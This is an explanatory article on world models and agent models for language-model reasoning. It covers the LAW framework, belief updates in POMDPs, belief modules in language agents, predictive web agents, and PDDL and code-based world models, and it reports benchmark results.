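# World Models and Agent Models in Machine Reasoning

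## What world models and agent models are

A world model takes a description of a situation and an action, and predicts the situation that follows. An agent model describes a decision-maker. It combines a goal, beliefs about what the decision-maker can't see, a world model, and a procedure for choosing actions by looking ahead. Psychologists have used both ideas to explain how people and animals think, and engineers have built both into robots and game-playing programs. In *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models*, Hu and Shu (2023) proposed that a machine should reason the way an agent plans, by consulting a world model, and that large language models should supply the computation. They named this framework LAW, for language, agent and world.

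A large language model is a neural network that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word from all the words before it. It computes P(x_t | x_{1:t−1}), the probability of each possible word x_t at position t given the preceding words. To write, it picks a word from that distribution, appends it, and predicts again. A model that answers a multi-step problem directly has no chance to work through the steps first. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a large enough model will work through the steps in writing if it is first shown a few solved problems (eight in most of the arithmetic tests) with the working before the answer. The paper calls this working a chain of thought. In one of its problems, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 with ordinary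 prompting, but with chain-of-thought prompting it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

On GSM8K, a collection of math word problems, this more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. The content of the steps seems to have mattered. When Wei and colleagues had two large models write a row of dots in place of the working, or give the working after the answer, the models did about as well as with no working. Text-based reasoning means that a language model writes intermediate steps and then an answer, with no separate model or search procedure. Current models do this without examples and at much greater length.

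### States, actions and predictions

Blocksworld, an old test problem for planning programs, shows what a chain of thought can leave out. Colored blocks stand on a table, alone or in stacks, and a hand that holds one block at a time must move them into a target arrangement. The version in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) allows four kinds of action: pick up a block from the table, put a block on the table, stack a block on another, and take a block off another. The hand can't take a block that has another on top.

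Suppose the red block sits on the blue one, the orange block stands alone, and the goal is to put blue on orange. The plan "unstack red from blue, pick up blue, stack blue on orange" sounds reasonable but fails at the second move, because the hand is still holding red. Anyone who wrote down the situation after each move would catch the mistake, since the first note would read "red in hand, blue clear, orange clear" and picking up a block requires an empty hand. A list of moves alone doesn't record what the hand is holding, and after one mistake the rest of the list is useless.

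Such a note is a *state*, a description of how things stand at one moment that is complete enough to predict what an action will do. A note that listed every stack correctly but left out the hand wouldn't be a state, because the effect of an action also depends on the hand. States needn't be physical. For math problems, Hao and colleagues treat the values worked out so far as the state and the next sub-question as the action.

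A world model is a function T(s'|s,a) that gives the probability that the next state is s' when an agent takes action a in state s. In Blocksworld, all of the probability falls on a single s', while for a basketball on its way to the hoop it is spread over many. Feeding each predicted state back into the model with a new action produces a *rollout*, a sequence of imagined actions and predicted states.

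To choose an action, the agent also needs a *reward*, a number for how good a state or action is for its goal. One of the rewards that Hao and colleagues use in Blocksworld increases with the number of goal conditions that the predicted state meets. A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent knows to what it does, and it can be as simple as a thermostat's. An agent can also choose an action by *planning*, which takes more computation because the agent predicts the consequences of several actions and compares them before acting.

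Not everyone uses "world model" in this sense. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict, and its own definition covers only the physical world. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that computer-vision researchers often mean a generator of video or 3D scenes and may judge it by how the frames look, while reinforcement-learning researchers, who train programs by trial and error, ask whether the model helps an agent do its task. The survey *World Models* (2026) recommends separating models that predict states given actions from simulators that generate realistic footage and may not take actions as input.

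Under the definition T(s'|s,a), a system works as a world model if it predicts the next state from the current state and an action, regardless of how it is built. A language model that reads "red on blue; unstack red" and writes the new arrangement is acting as a world model, and so is a forty-line program that does the same. A video generator that doesn't take actions as input isn't a world model, no matter how good its footage is.

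Researchers also disagree somewhat about what a world model includes. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) gives three distributions as the typical definition: a transition model p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t), an observation model p(o_t|s_t) for what the agent perceives in a given state, and a reward model p(r_t|s_t,a_t). Hu and Shu put the reward in the agent, which makes sense if two agents with different goals are to share a model of the same kitchen.

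### The four parts of an agent model

Everything in Blocksworld is in plain view, but homes are harder because some objects are hidden. Suppose Ana asks a home robot for her cup. The cup is in the cupboard with probability 0.7 or in the dishwasher with probability 0.3, and the robot can't see into either without opening it. Hu and Shu use a similar example, in which a robot hears the command "give me a cup". Their minimum definition of an agent model has four parts, and Ana's robot needs all of them.

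The *goal* is to get the cup to Ana. It defines a reward function, which can also penalize actions so that a quick fetch scores better than a slow one. The *belief* is a probability distribution over the states that might be the true one, here 0.7 and 0.3. An agent with a full view of the world would not need it. The *world model* predicts what happens when the robot opens a door, how long each route takes, and which routes run into the table. This model is the agent's own and may be wrong. In Hu and Shu's example, a basketball may not land where the thrower imagined it would. *Planning* searches for the actions that earn the most reward, using the world model to simulate ahead from the states that are possible under the belief.

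Each part can fail on its own, so keeping them separate makes faults easier to find and repair. If the robot comes back empty-handed, its belief may be stale (somebody emptied the dishwasher an hour ago), or its world model may lack the fact that the cupboard door sticks. If it comes back with somebody else's cup, the goal was probably wrong. If it checks the cupboard, crosses the kitchen, and then checks the cupboard again, the fault is in the planner. Each of these faults needs a different repair. A single network that maps "fetch Ana's cup" straight to motor commands can make the same mistakes, but it's much harder to tell which one has happened.

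So far the robot plans for itself without considering other minds. Hu and Shu call this a level-0 agent model. A level-1 agent model contains a model of a level-0 agent and reasons about it. If Ana gives up waiting, walks past the cupboard and opens the dishwasher, a robot with a level-1 model can look for a goal and a belief that would make her actions sensible. She may want her cup and think it's in the dishwasher, or she may have a dirty plate. Inferring goals and beliefs from actions, on the assumption that the actor plans, is called *inverse planning*.

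The robot now has to track both its own belief about the cup and its estimate of Ana's, and the two can disagree. The nesting can go beyond level 1, since Ana may have a view about what the robot thinks, and Hu and Shu allow for these higher levels.

### Where the ideas came from

*Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) traces the notion of a mental model to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In 1943 Craik suggested that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and runs them faster than real time, so that it can act on what they predict. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of shafts and gears that looks nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea. Craik thought reasoning depended on verbal rules, not on these models. Philip Johnson-Laird, whose book *Mental Models* appeared in 1983, argued instead that people imagine the situations that the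 premises allow and accept a conclusion that holds in all of them. The debate over whether machines should reason in sentences or with models is similar.

Histories of the subject usually cite Edward Tolman's 1948 article "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" as an early claim that animals carry an inner picture of their surroundings. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that this interpretation reads later psychology into the article and badly distorts it.

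Work on agent models draws most on Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have a *theory of mind*, meaning that they attribute mental states to themselves and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because attributing them helps to predict behavior. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a man trying to reach bananas, then offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, with all three errors on the same problem. Premack and Woodruff acknowledged that this experiment couldn't rule out that Sarah was only completing sequences she already knew. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, judged that research on apes had made no substantial progress on the question. Premack and Woodruff's definition is still used despite the doubts about the chimpanzee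 evidence, and Hu and Shu adopt it for their level-1 models.

Machine learning researchers have paired agents with learned models since at least 1990. *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback* (Schmidhuber, 1990) describes two neural networks, a control network that acts and a model network that predicts what the control network will sense next, including signals of "pain". The control network adjusts its connections to reduce the predicted pain. Schmidhuber also noted that if both networks learn at once, an imperfect model can lead the controller to repeat the same silly actions, so the model never gets the experience that would correct it. *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (Thrun, Möller and Linden, 1990) describes a related method that improves a proposed plan by running it through a chain of learned world models.

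### Language models as the backend

Hu and Shu added a distinction between what they call the *abstraction* and the *backend*. World and agent models are the abstraction, which specifies what a reasoning system keeps track of (states, beliefs, rewards) and how those combine into a decision. Language models are the backend that computes them. The clearest example is a system built by Hao and colleagues, including Hu. A single language model proposes an action under one prompt, then under another prompt receives the current state and the action and writes the next state. This produces traces that alternate between states and actions, and Monte Carlo tree search selects which traces to extend.

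A language model can also serve as just one component. Hu and Shu point to systems in which it writes only the plan, writes only the reward for a conventional robot controller, or turns a verbal description of a situation into a program that serves as the model of that situation. They knew of hardly any work that used a language model as a separate belief module.

Three complaints about language models as they stood in 2023 motivate the slots, even though the same network does all the work. First, at inference, the model produces its text word by word, left to right, in a single pass, without comparing alternatives. Hu and Shu liken this to snap intuition in people. Second, the model learns by imitating text that others wrote, whereas a chef learns by cooking a dish, tasting it and changing the recipe. Third, writers leave out most of what they could see and what they wanted, so text is a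 poorly grounded record of the world. It is sometimes an inefficient one too. Describing every difference between two leaves might take a long paragraph, where a small picture would do.

These theses need testing. Hu and Shu's position paper has no experiments of its own and illustrates its complaints with a few failures by models such as GPT-4. Hao and colleagues cite harder evidence, a 1% success rate for GPT-3 at making Blocksworld plans, compared with 78% for people. But GPT-3 dates from 2020, and its result doesn't show how well current language models can plan. Current models write long chains of thought in which they can abandon a line of reasoning and start over, and many have trained by trial and error on tasks where the result is checked.

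One of Hu and Shu's criticisms, that chain of thought typically lists actions without the states between them, was too broad even at the time. It fits Blocksworld and one of the examples in Wei and colleagues, where a robot must bring something that isn't a fruit and the plan is to find the energy bar, pick it up, find the user, and put it down. But in the apple problem, "23 − 20 = 3" is a predicted state, the number of apples after lunch. Another of their tasks, labeled "state tracking", asks whether a coin is still heads up after some people have flipped it and others haven't. So a chain of thought can contain a world model's predictions, but it doesn't have to. LAW requires a predicted state after every action and adds a procedure that can go back and compare branches. It is unclear how much that requirement helps once models track states in their text without it.

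Hu and Shu name some limits of their proposal. Using a language model as the backend implies discrete symbols, but a single continuous space of learned numbers might work as well for a world model or an agent model. They suspect that symbols help with learning causal structure, but say this is unclear. They also assume that goals or rewards drive behavior, though social norms can drive it too. For example, a guest may leave Ana's cupboards shut despite wanting a cup and knowing where the cups are. Finally, they set aside any limits of the Transformer itself, the network design behind nearly all language models.

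A 2025 LAW workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, took up the framework and also asked, first on its list of questions, whether language models already have implicit world models. An *explicit* model is a component or output that someone can read and query, like the written state after each Blocksworld move. An *implicit* model is encoded in a network's weights and activations. If a network already tracks the blocks internally and uses that information, writing the state out may add little beyond a record that people can check.

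## Beliefs about what the system cannot see

Suppose Ana's robot kept only its best guess, "the cup is in the cupboard". It would store the same guess whether the probability was 51% or 99%, although it should act differently in the two cases. If the cupboard turned out to be empty, the robot would have no second place to try.

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) uses a standard toy problem that shows what an agent loses by storing only its best guess. A tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the other door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen, which uses up 1 point and gives the correct side 85% of the time. An agent that starts with no idea where the tiger is and hears it on the left should assign "left" a probability of 0.85. Opening the right-hand door would then earn 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average,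 so it's better to listen again. If the second sound also comes from the left, the probability rises to 0.97 and opening the right-hand door would earn about 6.7 points on average. The best guess is "left" after both sounds, so an agent that stored only the guess couldn't tell that it should listen again after the first and open the door after the second.

### The belief update

The usual formal setting for such problems is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a set of possible observations, and a starting distribution over the states. It also has:

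- T(s'|s,a), the world model.
- O(o|s',a), the observation model, which gives the probability that the agent perceives o when action a has led to state s'.
- R(s,a), the reward, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The agent never sees the state itself, only observations such as a camera image. So it keeps a belief b(s), the probability of each state s given everything it has done and seen. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

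b'(s') ∝ O(o|s',a) Σ_s T(s'|s,a) b(s)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Multiplying the old belief b(s) by T(s'|s,a) and summing over every s gives the probability that the world is now in s', before the agent has looked. This is the prediction step. Multiplying by O(o|s',a) then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely, which is the correction step. The sign ∝ means that each result must still be divided by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

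In the kitchen, the robot starts with a probability of 0.70 that the cup is in the cupboard and 0.30 that it's in the dishwasher. It glances into the cupboard and sees no cup, but 20% of the time its camera misses a cup that is there. A glance doesn't move anything, so the prediction step doesn't change either probability. Seeing nothing has probability 0.2 if the cup is in the cupboard and 1 if it's in the dishwasher. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.14 and 0.30, which add up to 0.44, so the cupboard falls to 0.14/0.44 = 0.32 and the dishwasher rises to 0.68. A second empty glance would lower the cupboard to about 0.09 if the camera's misses were independent. They may well not be, since a cup behind a bowl stays hidden from the same angle.

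The prediction step matters when things move. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody unloads the dishwasher into the cupboard while the robot is out of the room. When the robot returns, the cupboard's probability should rise from 0.32 to 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.39, even though the robot has seen nothing new. Chattopadhayay and Halder accidentally left this step out of an earlier version of their algorithm, which made its beliefs wrong whenever the state could change.

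If T and O are right, the belief is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning it holds all the information from the past that the agent needs to choose well. The agent can then throw away its log of actions and observations. This is attractive for language agents, whose logs grow with every step.

### When the exact update costs too much

The exact update considers every pair of old and new states, so the computation grows with the square of the number of states. A cup with two possible places has two states. Twenty objects that could each be in any of thirty places have 30^20, or about 3.5 × 10^29. Finding the best actions is even harder. Chattopadhayay and Halder cite proofs that the exact problem is PSPACE-hard for a limited number of steps, which almost certainly rules out a fast general method. They also cite proofs that it is undecidable without a limit, so no algorithm can solve every case.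 Outside games and laboratories, people usually don't know T and O.

One shortcut is to track each object separately. This replaces the 30^20 states with 20 × 30 = 600 probabilities, but loses relationships between objects, such as cups tending to sit together. Another shortcut is a *particle filter*, which holds perhaps a few hundred sampled states, uses the world model to predict how each one changes, and copies the ones that fit the new observation. If none of the samples is near the truth, further observations may not help, because the filter can only reweight the possibilities it still holds.

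Language agents mostly record their beliefs as text. Some rewrite a summary after every step, and others keep a structured record with separate entries for details such as the agent's location and what it is carrying. Text can describe situations whose possible states nobody has listed, but nothing ensures that a rewritten summary follows the update rule.

### Belief modules in language agents

By default, agents still have no belief module. As *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes, many agents feed the whole interaction history to the language model and rely on it to work out the situation each time it acts. Hu and Shu suggested in 2023 that a separate module for belief updates could be valuable, and researchers have since built several.

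*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a small handwritten program to track where objects might be. One of its tests is ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. The program starts by giving equal probability to every place where the game can put a mug. When the agent searches a place and finds no mug, the program sets that place's probability to zero and rescales the rest. This is the kitchen update with a camera that never misses. With this rule, Ana's robot would rule out the cupboard for good after one bad glance. The agent can ask the program where the mug is without using up a move.

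To test whether the benefit came only from better note-taking, Kumar and colleagues built a memory-only version, which recorded what the agent had seen but, for a missing mug, only that it hadn't been found yet. Two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, consistently did better with the full belief. But the belief also contains the game's rules about where objects can be. In one episode, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find an egg that the game had put in the garbage can. Without the belief, the model ran out of moves, partly because it searched places where the game never puts eggs. Some of the advantage therefore comes from knowing the rules, and a version with the rules in the prompt would have shown how much.

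The other ablation is more convincing. It changed the game so that objects turned up in a few places much more often than in others, then gave some agents the possible places with probabilities and others the same places in random order without probabilities. Both groups had similar success, but the agents with probabilities needed fewer moves. The stronger model, Sonnet 4.6, needed less help. It nearly solved ALFWorld and a science game unaided and gained only a little speed there, but it gained substantially on BabyAI, a grid world with a limited field of view, which was harder for it.

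*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trains the belief module instead. A belief model keeps a list of separate claims about a text adventure, each with one of seven labels, from "confirmed" through "probable" and "possible" to "unknown". An action model receives the goal, this list and the latest observation, but not the history. Both start as copies of the same small language model and learn by trial and error. The action model is rewarded for winning, and the belief model is also rewarded for claims that another language model judges accurate and consistent. With Qwen3 4B, the pair won 79.3% of games, against 74.0% for the same model trained only to act. With the older Qwen2.5 3B, the figures were 72.8% and 58.3%. On cooking games, however, Qwen3 4B did better without the belief model (75.5% against 69.0%).

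Average success fell when Singh and colleagues removed parts of the system:

| Version | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Only two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| No trial-and-error training for the belief model | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| No such training, and a plain summary in place of labeled claims | 39.4% | 45.3% |

The last two rows differ mainly in the form of the belief, so using labeled claims instead of a plain summary added 11 or 12 points. Training the belief model added about twice that.

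The labels weren't very accurate. Singh and colleagues turned them into probabilities and computed a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth. It improved from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode. The paper calls the belief well calibrated, but answering "50%" to everything would have scored better, at 0.25. The scoring may be partly at fault, because it converts "unknown" to a probability near 0 and so treats it as a confident denial.

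*ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents perform when they keep a written belief instead of the full history. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1 and V3, without extra training. At each step the model rewrote its belief in plain language, then chose an action from that text alone. The five tasks included Wordle and Mastermind, where the player works out a secret word or code from feedback on guesses. Compared with agents that had the full history, success fell by up to 17% for Gemini, 58% for R1 and 50% for V3. Agents that had both the history and the written beliefs generally did better than those with beliefs alone, which suggests that the written beliefs left out useful information.

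Lidayan and colleagues also read the beliefs and found two main kinds of error. Models drew wrong conclusions from new feedback, for instance that a code couldn't repeat a character, and they recorded events that had never happened. An error in one summary carried over into the next. A contradictory observation could expose it, but by then the agent might have wasted too many turns to recover. The classical result about sufficient statistics doesn't apply to these agents, because it only covers beliefs that follow the update rule. When Lidayan and colleagues trained a model by rewarding beliefs that preserved past information, its gap to the full-history version on a collaborative coding task shrank from 21% to 8%.

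Long-term memories have a similar weakness. *Belief Memory* (2026) argues that existing memory systems turn noisy observations into definite conclusions and store them as fact. If Ana drinks tea one afternoon, a robot with such a memory might note "Ana prefers tea" without recording the possibility that the coffee had run out.

Definite entries also become outdated. "Cup: in the dishwasher" may be right at nine o'clock and wrong at ten. The prediction step accounts for this by shifting some probability to other locations as time passes, but it needs a model of what other people in the house are likely to do. Kumar and colleagues didn't need one because nobody else moves things in ALFWorld, so their results don't show how well such a program would work in a shared kitchen. *Seeing Isn't Believing* uses the term *belief inertia* for a related fault, in which agents keep old beliefs despite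 what they see.

### Testing whether language models update correctly

An agent's updating can be tested without reading its beliefs from the inside. Probability theory requires the *martingale property*, which says that a belief must equal the probability-weighted average of the beliefs the agent might hold after looking. Before the robot glances into the cupboard, its belief that the cup is there is 0.70. It has a 0.56 chance of seeing the cup, which would raise that belief to 1, and a 0.44 chance of seeing nothing, which would lower it to 0.32. The average is 0.56 × 1 + 0.44 × 0.32 = 0.70. An agent that expects its belief to rise should already have raised it. Another requirement, *exchangeability*, is that the order of the evidence shouldn't matter when it carries no information. The review *Everything Is Prediction* reports that language models pass such tests only partially. For example,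 changing the order of the examples in a prompt changes their predictions.

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes a more practical test, in which the hidden state is a traveler's preferences. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, stops and price, and then learns which one the simulated traveler chose. There are only 624 possible travelers, so a program can compute the exact belief after every round. To measure progress, Qiu and colleagues had the models predict choices from 100 new sets of flights after each round.

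The exact program was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51% and GPT-4.1 Mini from 40% to 42%, while Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, barely above the 33% expected from random guessing. People improved from 39% to 47%. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor extending the game to 30 rounds produced a meaningful improvement. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight. This is a form of overconfidence, although it can work. With real people as the travelers, the untrained models did well from the start, probably because many people do want cheap flights, but they didn't learn from the travelers' choices.

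Qiu and colleagues then trained small models to imitate the exact program, including its wrong guesses in early rounds. Gemma rose to 57% after one round and 76% after five. Training on the correct choices instead gave only 50% and 61%. A plausible reason is that the correct choice in round one often depends on facts about the traveler that nobody could know yet, so a model that imitates it learns to commit too early. Gemma also improved from 54% to 73% at shopping for real products, a task it had not practiced. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether newer models trained specifically to reason in text would benefit.

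A model can have accurate beliefs and still act badly. Qiu and colleagues asked models to rate a traveler's preferences, then computed a flight recommendation from those ratings. These recommendations were generally better than the ones the models made directly. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples from a fully visible grid world in which the model gpt-oss-20b correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction, and chose it anyway.

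## Predicting consequences in words or in code

To predict what will happen when it opens a door, Ana's robot needs the world model, T(s'|s,a), as well as an estimate of where the cup is. To supply one, a language model can either write out the next state each time the agent considers an action, or write a program once that then makes the predictions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, describes the second approach as moving the world model out of the network and into something people can inspect, replay and verify.

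### Predicting a web page before clicking

Web agents have a good reason to predict in words, because trying things out can be costly. An agent can't easily take back an order, and nobody has the code and databases behind most websites. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built an agent called WebDreamer that imagines the result of each action before choosing one. It repeats four steps:

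1. A language model looks at a screenshot of the page, proposes several actions, and drops the ones that seem irrelevant.
2. For each remaining action, a language model writes a short description of what would change on the page.
3. A language model rates each imagined outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the system averages several ratings.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest average and looks at the real page that follows.

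In one example, the candidate actions were clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics", and typing "Disk" into a text box. "Electronics" got the highest score, 0.8, so the agent clicked it.

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with a reactive agent, which picks an action without predicting anything, and with tree search, which explores by really clicking and then backs up to try another route. These are the success rates on three sets of web tasks:

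| Method | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| Tree search | 26.2% | not feasible | not feasible |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o predicts | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| WebDreamer, Qwen2-VL-7B predicts | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| WebDreamer, Dreamer-7B predicts | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |

Tree search did best where it could run. It backs up by resetting the website and repeating its earlier actions, which works on VisualWebArena's private copies of websites but not on live ones. It was also slow, taking about 13 minutes on a shopping task, compared with 3 minutes for WebDreamer and a minute and a half for the reactive agent. WebDreamer's gain on Mind2Web-Live is only five tasks, so it would be weak evidence without the other two results.

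To test whether the ratings alone explained the improvement, Gu and colleagues had the model rate the actions directly, without imagining pages, and most of the improvement disappeared. Imagining two or three steps ahead also reduced the benefit. To imagine a second step, the model has to propose an action on a page it has only described, and it tended to propose helpful-looking actions that the described page didn't offer. The different routes then all looked about equally promising.

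### Training the predictor

The last two rows of the table show the same small network before and after training. Gu and colleagues made Dreamer-7B by having a program explore websites and record 3.1 million interactions, then training the network to describe what each action had changed. After training, it performed nearly as well as GPT-4o.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, found that language models needed such training. They gave four models a page and an action, and asked which of two pages came next. The models averaged 55%, compared with 50% for guessing, and people did far better. The test was harsh because the wrong page came from the same session and had similar wording, and an agent can often choose well with a rougher prediction. But the models could make use of good predictions. When GPT-4o saw the true result of each of ten candidate actions,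 it picked the right action 73% of the time, up from 53%.

Chae and colleagues then trained their own predictor, based on Llama 3.1 8B. A click usually leaves most of a page unchanged, and a whole page took about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). So they used a program to list what each action had added, deleted or updated, had a language model turn the list into a short description, and trained the predictor to write only that description. On 200 tasks, the agent succeeded 22% of the time with this predictor and 18% with no predictions. With a predictor that wrote out the whole page, it succeeded 14.5% of the time, less often than with no predictions.

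A predictor can also improve after deployment. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the network stays fixed but its prompt changes. Before each prediction, the system looks up what happened after similar actions. When a prediction is wrong, a language model writes a rule to prevent the same mistake. The system also hides a prediction from the agent if the predictor gave its own words a low average probability.

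With the model Gemma 4 26B, the share of predictions that exactly matched the next message in ALFWorld, the household text game, rose from 3.6% to 52.9%. Some of that is probably the model picking up the game's stock phrases. The effect on the agent's success was much smaller:

| Game and agent model | No world model | Self-evolving world model |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Gemma 4 26B | 23.9% | 26.1% |
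| ScienceWorld, Gemma 4 26B | 44.4% | 52.2% |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 49.3% | 50.8% |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 65.6% | 63.3% |

ScienceWorld is a text game of simple science experiments, and a task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. For GPT-5.4-mini, the differences were within the margin of error. Two older kinds of world model often hurt performance, and one cut GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on ALFWorld to 38.8%. Zhang and colleagues point out that a wrong prediction matters only if it changes the agent's action and the agent can't recover after seeing the real result. A stronger model can also predict many consequences unaided, so a separate predictor has less to add.

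*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction only during training. An agent that learns by trial and error already produces a record of what followed each action, so the method trains the same network to predict those observations too. The total loss, which training tries to reduce, is

L = L_RL + λ L_WM

L_RL is the usual trial-and-error loss, and L_WM is the prediction loss. The weight λ shrinks as the agent's average score approaches the maximum, so prediction matters most while the agent is doing badly. The usual prediction loss for a token with probability p is −log p, which produces large updates for tokens that nobody could predict, such as product numbers. The method uses 1 − p instead, which produces very small updates when p is close to zero.

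With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a standard training method called GRPO, the extra loss raised success from 70.0% to 77.9% on ALFWorld and from 60.6% to 68.6% on WebShop, a simulated store. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a stronger training method, the gains were only 1.0 and 2.9 points. The trained agent needs no more compute to run, but it doesn't write down its predictions, so nobody can check them.

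In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) doubt that agents with working tools should predict observations at all. Search results depend on web pages that keep changing, and test results depend on the files on a particular machine. Their system instead judges whether a proposed step is likely to help, and rewrites it if not. It beat the best alternative by 3.2 to 6.7 points on average across six benchmarks. Despite its name, it isn't a world model in the sense of T(s'|s,a), because it doesn't predict a next state. The argument against predicting observations is strong for a web search, which the agent can just run, but much weaker for placing an order.

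### Rules that a planner can run

In Blocksworld, a person can write down every rule. The usual notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues introduced in 1998. This is the action of taking one block off another:

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
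               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (hand-empty))))
```

The parameters ?x and ?y stand for any two blocks. The preconditions list what must be true before the action. The effects list what the action makes true, with "not" marking what it makes false. A state is a list of facts, and any fact missing from the list counts as false.

Suppose again that red is on blue, orange stands alone, and the goal is to put blue on orange. To unstack red from blue, a simulator checks that the three preconditions are in the list, deletes the three facts marked "not", and adds "holding red" and "clear blue". It would then reject picking up blue, because "hand-empty" is no longer in the list. A planner uses the same rules to search for a plan. The simplest kind tries every action that the preconditions allow, then every action from each resulting state, until it reaches the goal. Here it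 finds four moves: unstack red from blue, put red on the table, pick up blue, and stack blue on orange.

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model only as a translator. A person supplies the file of actions, the model turns an English description of the starting state and the goal into PDDL, and an ordinary planner finds the plan. The translation can still be wrong. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a file with correct syntax that used an invented predicate, "empty", and left out the fact that block b1 was on the table. The invented predicate is easy to catch, because a planner will normally reject a predicate that the action file doesn't define. The missing fact is harder to notice, because the file is still valid PDDL but describes a different starting state.

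Basic PDDL gives each action one certain result. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong et al., 2023) represents uncertainty by using a language model to translate English into probabilistic programs, which make random choices. In its tug-of-war example, the program gives each player a random strength, lets players be lazy in some matches, and has the stronger team win. The sentence "Tom beat John" becomes a condition that rules out every run in which Tom lost, and a question about Tom's strength becomes a query about the remaining runs. This is a belief update like the robot's after it looks in the cupboard, but here the language model only writes the code, and a separate inference procedure does the arithmetic.

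The two styles can be combined. *CASSANDRA* (2026) uses code for effects that are certain, such as paying fixed salaries, and puts that code inside a larger probabilistic model.

### Programs that the agent repairs

Language models increasingly write the rules as well. *Code World Model* (2026) traces the approach to systems such as WorldCoder, in which a language model writes a Python program to model its environment and refines the program through experience. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write many small laws, each with a precondition and an effect as in PDDL, to explain the changes it has observed.

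*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) applied this to ten games, four of them new. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the rules in English and records of five games between random players. It wrote a Python version of the game, with functions for the legal moves, the result of each move, the rewards, and the end of the game. Every recorded move became a test of the code. When a test failed, Gemini got the error message and tried again. A search program then used the finished code to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations before each one.

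The code was correct for all five games without hidden information, and in each of them the player that used it beat Gemini choosing its own moves directly. The player matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten games. Gin rummy was the hardest to program because its scoring is complicated. After 500 calls to Gemini, the code still got more than a fifth of new moves wrong, but the player using it won because Gemini played gin rummy very badly.

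In games with hidden cards, a player also needs beliefs about what it can't see, so Gemini wrote a second function that guesses a hidden history consistent with what the player has seen. The tests could confirm that a guess was possible, but not that the function produced each possibility as often as it should. Lehrach and colleagues also tried a harder version in which the records never revealed the hidden information. In a bargaining game, the function passed every test made from the recorded games but failed about a third of the tests made from new games.

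In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave their agent no rules. One of their tests is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 public games. Each game shows a colored grid and offers up to seven actions, without instructions. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with first-time human players, who score 100 by definition.

The agent writes a program that predicts the next screen. Schema, the software around the agent, replays every action taken so far and reports each one whose result the program predicts wrongly. After repairing the program, the agent uses it to search for a plan. Schema carries out the plan one action at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction, which the agent then uses to repair the program again.

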